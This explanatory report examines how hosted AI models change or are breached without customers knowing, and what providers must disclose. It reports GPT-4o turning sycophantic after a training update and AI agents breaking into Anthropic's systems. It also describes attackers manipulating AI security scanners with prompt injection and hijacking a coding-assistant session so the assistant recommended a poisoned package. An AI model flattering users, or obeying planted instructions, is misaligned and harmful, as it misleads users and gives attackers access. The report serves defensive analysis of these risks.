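Anthropic's monitoring worked at least in part. A spokesperson said that Anthropic had "flagged some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral made its report, and that it cut off access the same day. It is unclear from this statement how much went unflagged. No one has publicly named the suppliers or the flaws, so we can't tell exactly which log would have revealed the rest. A likely candidate is the supplier's log of who opened which records, which a customer can read only if the supplier provides it.

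Anthropic also says it has no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaws (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). How reassuring that is depends on how far back the suppliers' records go. If a supplier had kept them for only 30 days, they would no longer show an intrusion from the previous spring.

Cathedral got in through the flaws, and the connections between the suppliers' products and Anthropic's systems determined how much it could reach. Monitoring then seems to have shortened the incident, and this is the clearest example here of it working.

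Access rules also failed in an earlier case at Anthropic. In April 2026 outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was offering only to selected users. An expert quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) said that this had taken only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". The model's existence had first become public through another security lapse, when journalists noticed details of it in a publicly accessible database, according to Fortune (2026), which broke that story.

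### What investigators see now

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) draws on break-ins that the Google-owned security firm investigated for its clients. In March 2026, the month of the LiteLLM compromise, Mandiant responded to numerous software supply-chain incidents that it associates with a group called UNC6780 or TeamPCP. The group stole companies' own AI data and credentials for AI services. It also manipulated AI-based security scanners with prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model will read. These incidents, along with LiteLLM's suspicion about Trivy, are reasons for caution when buying visibility tools. A scanner needs access to what it inspects, so an attacker who can control or fool it may gain that access as well as avoid detection.

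One of Mandiant's cases shows how little can be learned from an ordinary access log. An attacker hijacked a session between a developer at a software company and an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a package the attacker had poisoned. Once it was installed, the attacker stole access tokens and released a self-copying program into about 100 of the company's code repositories. The program took passwords and source code. The attacker then poisoned one of the company's own packages, and a second employee installed it.

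Much of this happened through the developer's own session, so an activity log would have attributed it to an employee with authorised access. The pattern was unusual, though, because few developers have reason to change 100 repositories at once. This supports Mandiant's call for "real-time behavioral telemetry", a live record of what accounts and programs do that staff or software can compare with their usual behaviour.

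Google sells security services, so it gains when companies accept that advice. But the controls Mandiant lists for this case are mostly restrictions. It tells companies to check recommended packages against approved lists, keep credentials where coding tools cannot read them, and route all package downloads through an internal store, which would also record each installation. Google gives one of its own products as an example of such a store. Mandiant also reports that software vulnerabilities were the most common way into victims' systems for the sixth year running. The stolen model access in 2024 and Cathedral's test both began that way.

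The speed of attacks strengthens the argument for live monitoring. Mandiant says that attackers now hand whole stages of an operation to AI agents. A security team that read its logs once a day might have learned of Cathedral's agents only after they had got in. When *r* is high, a complete log read the next morning may be less useful than a crude alert that cuts off an account within minutes.

These cases suggest that the insurer should first repair exposed software and narrow permissions, then add alerts on spending, unusual callers and large changes. Fuller logs would come next, mainly to establish afterwards what an intruder had taken. The incidents all concern data, credentials or access to systems, so they offer no guidance on hidden model updates.

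Published incidents are also a biased sample. Nobody can write about an attack that missing records hid completely, and investigators such as Mandiant's usually arrive after a client has noticed that something is wrong. Published incidents therefore probably understate, by an unknown amount, how often poor visibility lets an intruder go undetected. If Wiz had not come across Microsoft's link in 2023, it might have stayed open for years longer without appearing in any list of incidents.

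## How do hosted models change without customers knowing?

The insurer's hosted summariser can start giving different answers even if the insurer hasn't changed its code, its prompts or the model name it chose. The provider uses that name for a set of weights and a lot of other software, and it can replace any of these parts. Most of the changes described below were faults or business decisions.

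### The layers behind one name

When the insurer's application sends a claim to the hosted model, a router first picks which group of servers will answer, and these groups can differ. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Claude runs on three families of chips (AWS's Trainium, NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs), and each needs its own optimisations. In 2025 Anthropic also had separate servers for very long documents. A change to the routing rules can therefore change an answer even when the model stays the same.

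The provider may then add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the customer's text. Companies that call a model directly usually write their own, but finished products such as chatbots and coding assistants come with one that the provider edits. A setting called reasoning effort controls how long the model reasons before it answers. If the insurer's application doesn't specify an effort level, it gets the provider's default, so a new default can change the summaries. Filters check requests and answers for forbidden content and may block a request or pass it to a different model.

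A provider can change a model's weights without changing its size or design. On 31 July 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced the model behind the name deepseek-v4-flash with a new version. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) says the company redid only the post-training, the late stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The new version was no larger than the old one, so a customer who monitored only response times might well have missed the change.

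Providers also choose a model's numerical precision, which is the number of bits used for each number. Using fewer bits saves memory and money but rounds the weights more coarsely, since a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running that DeepSeek model on one's own machines, describes a version that already stores some weights in 4 bits and others in 8 or 16. A host that rounded the 8-bit weights to 4 bits would be running a slightly different model but could still use the same name.

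Finally, inference software runs the calculation and picks each token. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) announced in February that GPT-5.2 ran about 40% faster and that its weights were unchanged. A speed-up like this need not alter any answers, but customers can't tell from the announcement whether it did. In March, OpenAI fixed a small bug in the part of GPT-5.4 that processes images and told customers that some image tasks might improve. An insurer that used GPT-5.4 to describe photographs of damaged cars could have received different descriptions after the fix, under the same model name.

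A model's behavior can also depend on which interface the customer uses. *OpenAI Responses API changes models’ behavior*, a post by researchers, reports that the same models sometimes behaved quite differently through OpenAI's two main interfaces. The researchers suspected that this affected only fine-tuned models, but had not checked.

### Aliases, snapshots and what providers promise

Customers can control some of these changes by choosing which model name to use. An alias is a name that the provider may point to different versions over time, while a snapshot name is meant to keep referring to one version. Aliases save customers the work of upgrading, and snapshots let them test a new version before adopting it.

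Of OpenAI's model names, chat-latest is the one whose underlying model is most likely to change. In May 2026 it pointed to the newest "Instant" model in ChatGPT. By August OpenAI described it as the newest model for Plus and Pro subscribers, so both the model and the rule for choosing it had changed. OpenAI recommends other names for production use. It also calls chat-latest a "snapshot" while promising to update it regularly, so customers can't assume that a model labeled a snapshot will stay the same. Another alias, gpt-5.6, points to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three models in that family.

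A model can also change while keeping its product name. In February 2026 OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.2 Instant that changed its style and tone, and in May it announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant. Both updates reached ChatGPT and the API, the interface through which programs call the model, and neither model was renamed. In its API reference, copied in *Backward compatibility*, OpenAI advises developers who want consistent behaviour to use pinned versions and run their own tests. It warns that the same prompt may work differently in two snapshots of one model.

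Anthropic makes a stronger promise about weights, but its model names are easy to misread. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. Anthropic dropped dates from its names with the 4.6 generation, so an engineer used to the older scheme could easily mistake claude-sonnet-4-6 for an alias.

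Anthropic says in a guide that it doesn't update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, but that other parts of the system can change. These include the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks tokens from the model's probabilities. If a stable model starts behaving differently, Anthropic says, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update. The insurer could therefore see a model's behavior change even though its weights haven't.

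Google makes a looser promise about its stable Gemini models, which it says "usually don't change". Its "latest" aliases switch to each new release, which may be a preview or experimental model, after two weeks' notice by email. The auto-updated aliases on Google Cloud switch only to the latest stable model. Two weeks might be enough for the insurer to rerun its tests, if the email reaches a current employee.

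On Azure, customers choose one of three update policies when setting up a standard deployment: move to each new default version, move only when the current version retires, or never move automatically. Under the third policy, the deployment stops working when its model version retires. This may be the safest choice for the insurer, because failed requests trigger an alarm but a switch to an unfamiliar model doesn't. Someone must still track the retirement date, and Microsoft warns that models need continued attention after setup.

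Anthropic gives the same assurance about fixed snapshots for Claude on Amazon Bedrock as on its own service. Bedrock also offers a choice of where the model runs. Anthropic says global endpoints route each request to wherever capacity is available, while regional endpoints keep the data in a chosen area. The insurer can therefore read a prefix such as "global." in the model name as a routing setting, not a sign of a new version. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* stated in 2025 that models with the same snapshot date were identical on every platform. That may be true of the weights, but faults that year affected customers of Anthropic's own API and not those on Bedrock and Google Cloud.

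The best-known early evidence that hosted models change comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the second fall came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. The study also doesn't show that a snapshot changed silently, because OpenAI had given the two versions separate names. It does show that an application can break when an alias moves to a new version, which was OpenAI's own reason for offering snapshots. In a 2023 statement quoted in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, OpenAI acknowledged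 that a new version might do worse on some tasks.

### What changed in the documented cases

| Case | What changed | What customers heard at the time | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights | A brief release note | Faulty training update |
| Grok, February and May 2025 | System prompt | Nothing until users noticed | Employees acting without approval |
| Grok, July 2025 | Instructions added by surrounding software | Nothing until users noticed | Faulty code update |
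| Claude, August–September 2025 | Routing, server settings, token selection | Nothing until users complained | Three infrastructure bugs |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Default effort, stored reasoning, system prompt | A notice about the effort setting | Two product decisions and a bug |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Limits on some requests | The policy, but not when it applied | Deliberate restriction |
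| DeepSeek, September 2026 | Model behind an existing name | Public notice | Product replacement |

Only the February and May changes to Grok look like security events, because someone inside the company reportedly altered the system without the required approval. The May case is clearer. None of the other cases involved an intruder, as far as the companies' accounts show.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

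In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three separate bugs.

The first bug began on 5 August, when the router started sending some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for documents of up to a million tokens. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the problem much worse, and 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted in the peak hour on 31 August. The risk varied greatly depending on where customers bought access to the model. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

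About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, which could happen even if the rate per request was low. If each new conversation had a 0.8% chance of starting on the wrong server, a user would have a 30% chance of being misrouted at least once in about 45 conversations (1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30). The routing was also "sticky", meaning follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so one user could get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague saw nothing wrong.

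The second bug came from a faulty setting that Anthropic applied to its TPU servers on 25 August. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or code might have an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September. The bug did not affect customers on Bedrock or Vertex AI.

The third bug came from a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude computed the probabilities of the next token in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, the program that prepares code for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4102 and 0.4105. Both round to the same number in the 16-bit format, but the second is higher in the 32-bit format. If two steps rank the tokens differently, the program may discard the most likely one.

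Anthropic had noticed a fault of this kind in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code, believed it had fixed the underlying cause, and removed the workaround. The removal exposed a second fault, in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens, but it sometimes returned completely wrong results. These errors occurred only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The method's behaviour also depended on whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

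Anthropic confirmed that this bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Nothing in its account contradicts this, although customers have no direct way to check.

### Three product changes in Claude Code

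Anthropic received another series of complaints in March and April 2026. This time, the model that developers called through the API was unaffected, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The problems were in Claude Code and two related products, which add their own prompts and settings before calling the model.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long pauses sometimes made the program appear frozen. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product, and users could switch back. Most kept the new default, and many complained that Claude seemed less intelligent. The company reversed the decision on 7 April.

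On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to Claude Code that was meant to save money and time when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every later turn in the session. Claude therefore had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug also made the program resend text that it would normally have kept in a cache, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

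The third change, on 16 April, added word limits to the system prompt: 25 words between tool calls and 100 words for a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm. When Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limits on 20 April.

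Some outside evidence supports this account. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who examined 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from reading code first to editing sooner, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These findings fit a lower effort setting and lost reasoning, but the audit alone could not show which change was responsible.

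InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's finding that instructions to be brief remained after Anthropic said it had withdrawn the word limits. The phrases the user quoted differ from the limits Anthropic described, so they may have been older instructions. The user's workaround reportedly improved Claude's output. InfoQ takes this as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but it is weak evidence without a controlled comparison.

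The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, Claude Code's toolkit, so the insurer would have been exposed to these faults if it had built its summariser on that. It would have avoided all three by calling the API directly. Building on a finished product usually saves development work, but it adds layers that someone else can change.

### GPT-4o and Grok

In April 2025, OpenAI released new weights for GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the system prompt on 27 April to reduce the problem, and began restoring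 the previous weights on 28 April, all under the name "GPT-4o".

Someone can substantially change a chatbot's behaviour by editing its system prompt, without touching the weights, as happened with Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025 users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the edit without asking for approval. On 14 May Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, bypassing its review process. It promised to publish its system prompts, monitor Grok around the clock, and stop employees from changing prompts without review.

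In July Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the software around the model, which had given the bot unintended instructions for 16 hours, and said the underlying language model was not at fault. All three explanations come from xAI, which has some reason to blame one employee rather than its own management. Even if xAI's explanations are accurate, the first two cases show that a single employee could change the answers of a widely used chatbot, and that the public noticed before the company announced anything.

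### DeepSeek's change of plan

The model behind a name can change even when the provider announces updates. DeepSeek regularly upgrades models in place and says so. It released at least ten new versions under its older name deepseek-chat between May 2024 and April 2026.

When DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 10 September 2026, it retired V4 Flash and redirected requests for deepseek-v4-flash to the new model. DeepSeek (2026) also announced that, from 14 September, all customers who requested the larger V4 Pro by its exact name, deepseek-v4-pro, would get V4.1 Flash instead, at its lower price, until a new Pro model was released.

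DeepSeek defended the plan in an email to customers, which lionkor (2026) posted online as *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*. The company claimed that V4.1 Flash had overtaken V4 Pro on "all key metrics", but its own scores were mixed. V4.1 Flash did better on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line (90.6 against 87.9), but worse on the difficult questions of Humanity's Last Exam without tools (36.8 against 42.7).

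*DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (The AI Downside, 2026) includes some of developers' more practical objections. One developer had checked a workflow on V4 Pro and did not want to start testing V4.1 Flash in live use. Another, who ran education software, said that every upgrade changed how closely the model followed safety instructions and required another safety review. These are good reasons to want a fixed version even if the replacement is better on average.

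DeepSeek dropped the plan for V4 Pro before the deadline, citing demand from users. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) confirms the timing. DeepSeek's change log lists the new decision under 10 September, but The AI Downside quoted the original plan from the same log that day. DeepSeek therefore appears to have rewritten the entry instead of adding another, and its separate launch notice still gives the abandoned plan. An investigator who checked either page months later could reach the wrong conclusion about what DeepSeek had told customers and when.

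Resellers can also switch customers to a different model. CloudBase (2026), a cloud platform that offers DeepSeek models, told customers that from 27 September it would redirect any remaining calls for an older model to the July version of V4 Flash. DeepSeek had by then retired the July version on its own service. The insurer would need to follow notices from whichever company served its requests, and possibly from the model's maker too.

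A company can avoid these switches by running the model itself, because DeepSeek publishes the weights. vLLM lists both the September version of V4.1 Flash and the 17 October update. Yotta Labs estimates that running either version requires a machine with about eight high-end graphics processors. The company would also have to choose the version explicitly, because vLLM's guide uses the October one by default.

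### Safeguards that users could not see

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a restriction on requests that might help someone build a competing frontier model (one of the most capable language models). Its other new safeguards visibly passed requests to an older model, but this one would "not be visible to the user", according to the original text preserved by Willison. It would make Fable less effective by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations as it ran (using steering vectors), or adding a small set of extra trained weights. Customers using the same model name would have received either the normal version or a deliberately weakened one, depending on the subject of their request.

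Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable could speed up AI developers who lacked adequate safeguards. A hidden limit may also be harder for a competitor to find and work around. But Ready (2026) objected in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that a developer who received bad advice couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem had no solution or a hidden limit had taken effect. Ready's travel company trained small models for search and recommendations, and had no clear way to know whether the limit covered this work.

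thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's estimate that the restriction was narrow, affecting about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Ready gives the figure as 0.03% of developers, which is a different measure. The insurer's claim classifier would almost certainly not have been an intended target. Ready's objection still applies, because the system that selects requests to restrict will sometimes make mistakes, and customers who can't see the penalty have no reason to report them.

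Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours. Its *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, says Fable's apps now pass such requests to an Opus model and tell the user which model answered. In the API, the request fails by default and the response gives a reason. Developers can choose automatic fallback instead, and the response then records it. The restriction remains, but customers can now log when it affects a request.

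### Why the providers' own checks missed the faults

Anthropic took about a month to fix the routing bug of August 2025, even though it could see its own releases, settings and servers. One reason is that most of its tests measured average quality. Suppose a misrouted request was 20 percentage points more likely to fail. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate would rise by only 0.16 points. Even at the peak of 16%, it would rise by 3.2 points, although users whose requests were misrouted would have a much worse experience. Anthropic also notes that Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. A test that checked only the final result could therefore miss them.

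Small drops in a model's test score are hard to distinguish from chance. If a model has a 70% chance of passing each of 500 coding tasks, its score will typically vary by about two percentage points from run to run, and the difference between two runs by about three. A real drop of three points could easily be mistaken for random variation. Anthropic admitted after the 2025 faults that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

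Some tests also measured the wrong thing. OpenAI's routine evaluations of the April 2025 version of GPT-4o looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. A few expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the model anyway. User ratings were an especially poor safeguard because people often enjoy flattery.

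Overlapping changes made problems harder to diagnose. In both of Anthropic's episodes, users experienced different faults on different dates, so their reports together looked like a vague complaint that Claude had got worse. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August 2025, staff didn't at first connect them with that day's server change because it seemed routine. The company had a record of the change but lacked a good way to match it with the complaints.

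Privacy rules also slowed the work. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. These limits protect customers such as the insurer, but they also kept engineers from examining many of the bad answers. Anthropic responded by developing tools for investigating reported problems without weakening the limits. That seems better than giving engineers general access, although the company still depends on users to report faults.

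In 2026 Anthropic's employees often used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, which InfoQ gives as one reason they didn't notice the faults. This doesn't fully explain why they missed the caching bug, because Anthropic says it also failed to find the bug when testing public builds. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions, and otherwise it appeared only after an hour's break. The faulty code had also passed human review, automated review and several kinds of tests.

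Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the exact public build, test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, and release risky changes gradually. After the 2025 faults, it had already said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. The 2026 faults still got through, but they arose in a product built on top of those systems. Better AI reviewers may catch some future faults. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the code it depended on, the model found the caching bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. But that was one known bug, and Anthropic didn't say how many false alarms such a reviewer would raise in ordinary use.

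## What do providers have to disclose?

The insurer can learn about changes to its hosted summariser mostly from notices the provider chose to publish. European law requires the provider to document its model and keep the documentation current, but it sets no notice period for changes, and standard contracts let the provider change the model freely. The insurer has much stronger rights over the data it sends.

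### What providers publish

Published safety tests help the insurer only if the provider ran them on the model that now writes the summaries. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), checked whether outsiders could establish this from the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. The study's full standard required a provider to name the exact version it had evaluated, show in the API which version was answering, and explain which changes in behaviour would lead it to run new tests or narrow its earlier safety claims. None of the 13 did all three. If a provider doesn't explain when it runs new tests, the insurer might match its summariser to a test report and still not know whether the provider repeated the tests after replacing a filter.

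The researchers also ran four small probes of live services. One looked at answers that steer the user away from a risky request without refusing it, which a test that counts only refusals could miss. Another compared DeepSeek V3 at different endpoints. A third compared languages within one deployment, and the fourth repeated queries over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. Behaviour could vary in each of these ways, but the researchers couldn't tell why. For example, two hosts of DeepSeek V3 might differ in numerical precision, filters or the version they run, and public documentation doesn't show which. The probes illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

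*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that serve their own models. All nine put a version or date in their model names, and seven published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had evaluated, and no company gave outsiders a way to confirm that the served model matched the evaluated one. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. A customer can't tell which dated version produced the results.

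Eight of the nine companies kept a public change log, but these logs covered launches and prices more reliably than changes to existing models, and only two flagged changes relevant to safety. One person scored the companies, and a colleague then checked the evidence. The scores cover only what outsiders can see, so a company with a low score may still keep excellent internal records.

The same model can also differ between hosting companies. By default, Azure applies a content filter that OpenAI's own API does not. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model. It serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision at which it serves the same weights.

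*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. Every developer published a change log, but six had no public rules for versioning and retiring models. Mistral was one of the six, although by October 2026 it promised six months' notice of retirement in its documentation. Companies disclosed even less about data. The average score was 15% on the properties of training data, such as its size, languages and subject matter, and only IBM named the sources of its licensed data.

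The index also found that several companies, including Amazon, Google and Meta, did not explain in their privacy policies whether a deletion request removes a user's data from the training data. This would matter to the insurer if an examiner had pasted a claim into a consumer chatbot whose maker trains on conversations.

The average overall score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 41, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers had replaced more than half of the indicators and made others stricter, so the drop doesn't by itself show that companies became more secretive. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, which is better evidence that cooperation declined.

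### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems are mostly those used for listed purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring, where a bad decision can seriously harm someone. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after release. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the business using it to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. For most systems, the Act doesn't specify exactly what the logs must contain.

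These rules would probably not cover the insurer's two models, because the Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not the handling of motor claims. Even a health insurer would not yet have to comply. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope (2026), a leasing trade body. The law that delayed them, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

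The rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, are more useful to the insurer and already apply. Under Article 53, the maker of such a model must give documentation to businesses that build AI systems on it. The insurer qualifies because it built the summarising application, even though only its own staff use it. The documentation must explain the model's abilities and limits well enough for the insurer to meet its legal duties. An annex sets the minimum contents, which include the release date, the architecture, the number of parameters, the input and output formats, and the type and origin of the training data. The maker may still protect its trade secrets.

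The maker must also keep the documentation up to date, but updating it is not the same as warning customers about a change. Two of the Claude faults described earlier, misrouted requests and a faulty server setting, would not have altered any item on the annex's list. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) also reads the Act as setting no notice period for changes to a model on which someone else has built a high-risk system. The business selling that system has to monitor it throughout its life, even though the model's maker decides when the model changes.

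Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories fill in a standard form about each model, update it for new versions, and keep the earlier forms for ten years after the model's release. If a business building on the model needs more information to understand its abilities and limits, the signatory should normally provide it within 14 days. The insurer could use this provision to ask whether a signatory had changed the summariser's model in a given week, although the signatory might reply that the Code doesn't cover the question.

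Abraham and Bucknall criticise European rules for relying on terms such as "material" change without defining them clearly. The European Commission has suggested a threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns fine-tuning and would not cover a new system prompt.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict it or withdraw it from the market, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The insurer has no general right to see what the Commission obtains. But it can file a complaint as a business that builds on the model, which may be its best legal remedy if a provider refuses to supply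 the required documentation.

### What a contract can add

Facchini compared the public terms and documentation of six companies on 29 October 2026. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model or required the company to announce changes, and all of them let the company change or discontinue the service. Notice periods for retiring a model appeared in the documentation, which the companies can edit at any time.

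| Company | Stated notice before retiring a generally available model | What Facchini found in practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months | Three months for gpt-4.1, which closes in January 2027 |
| Mistral | Six months | Three months for mistral-large-2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | The model studied was still active |
| Google | None for stable models | Three and a half months for gemini-2.0-flash; gemini-3.7-flash redirected to gemini-3.8-flash from 8 October |
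| Together AI | Two to three weeks, or three days for a redirect | A removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1, with no date of notice |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice it had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. DeepSeek, the sixth company, made the model that Facchini accessed through Together AI.

The retirement date can also depend on who sells the model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September.

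These periods are short compared with how long businesses rely on a test. In New York City, an employer can use one bias audit of an AI hiring tool for up to a year. Facchini asked gpt-4.1 to make investment decisions about start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the test a year later under the same dated model name. Founders from elite universities received €16,950 more than others on average in September 2025 and €12,966 more in September 2026. The bias was in the same direction, but an auditor's figure from 2025 would have been wrong by 2026. Facchini could not determine the cause, partly because the 2025 responses did not include a record of which model produced them.

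Longer notice seems to help, though many customers act late anyway. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications that had moved away from retired models. Four in five moves came after the old model had stopped working, and late moves were more common when the provider had given less notice. The insurer should have notices sent to a shared address that someone checks, rather than to one engineer.

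Large customers can often negotiate changes to a provider's public terms. An insurer in the EU also has legal protection for the personal data in its claims. Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a contract with any company that processes this data on the insurer's behalf. That company needs the insurer's authorisation to use subcontractors. If the authorisation is general, the company must tell the insurer about each new subcontractor and give it a chance to object. The company must also allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends.

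The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to most insurers since January 2025, goes further. Contracts for computing services must specify where the supplier processes and stores data, and the supplier must notify the insurer before changing those locations. If the service supports a critical or important function, the insurer must also have the right to inspect and audit the supplier. Whether a claims summariser supports such a function depends on how badly its failure would disrupt the business.

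| What the insurer could demand | What it would learn | What it would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed version, with six months' notice of retirement in the contract itself | How long it has to test a replacement | Whether routing, filters or precision changed in the meantime |
| A version identifier in every response | Which version the provider reports for each summary | Whether the report is accurate |
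| A dated notice of every change to any layer | When to repeat its own tests | Which accidental changes the provider has not noticed |
| A retention limit and written confirmation of deletion | When copies of a claim should disappear | Whether a forgotten copy remains |
| A list of subcontractors, with notice of additions | Which companies may receive claims | Which company handled a particular claim |
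| An independent audit report or a right to inspect | Whether controls worked in the period and sample examined | What happened outside them |

The dated notice would be the most valuable addition because only the provider has that record. The clause should also cover seemingly routine changes, like the one that worsened Anthropic's routing fault in August 2025.

The insurer should also get written permission to test the model. Six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's study restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broad bans on competing use. Cohere, which earned a larger share of its available transparency points than any other provider, prohibits benchmarking outright. Private tests of a claims summariser are unlikely to provoke a dispute, but the risk is real for competitors. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a competing-use clause, and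 press reports listed benchmarking among its concerns.

### Why providers disclose less

Security is a legitimate reason to withhold some details, since an exact description of a new filter could help an attacker get round it. But the insurer needs to know only that the filter changed and when, so that it can repeat its tests. When Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, it gave customers this kind of notice, telling them that the model had a new safety filter and unchanged weights. Wan and colleagues also found that eight of the 13 companies described how they protect model weights from theft. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

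Companies also want to protect trade secrets, which is a stronger reason to withhold details of training data than of version changes. A list of data sources could help competitors, and Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits give companies another reason not to disclose their training data. IBM nevertheless disclosed all the information the index covers about its data and computing resources, so such disclosure is possible. But IBM sells mainly to businesses that ask for this information, and a company competing to build the most capable model might lose more by providing it.

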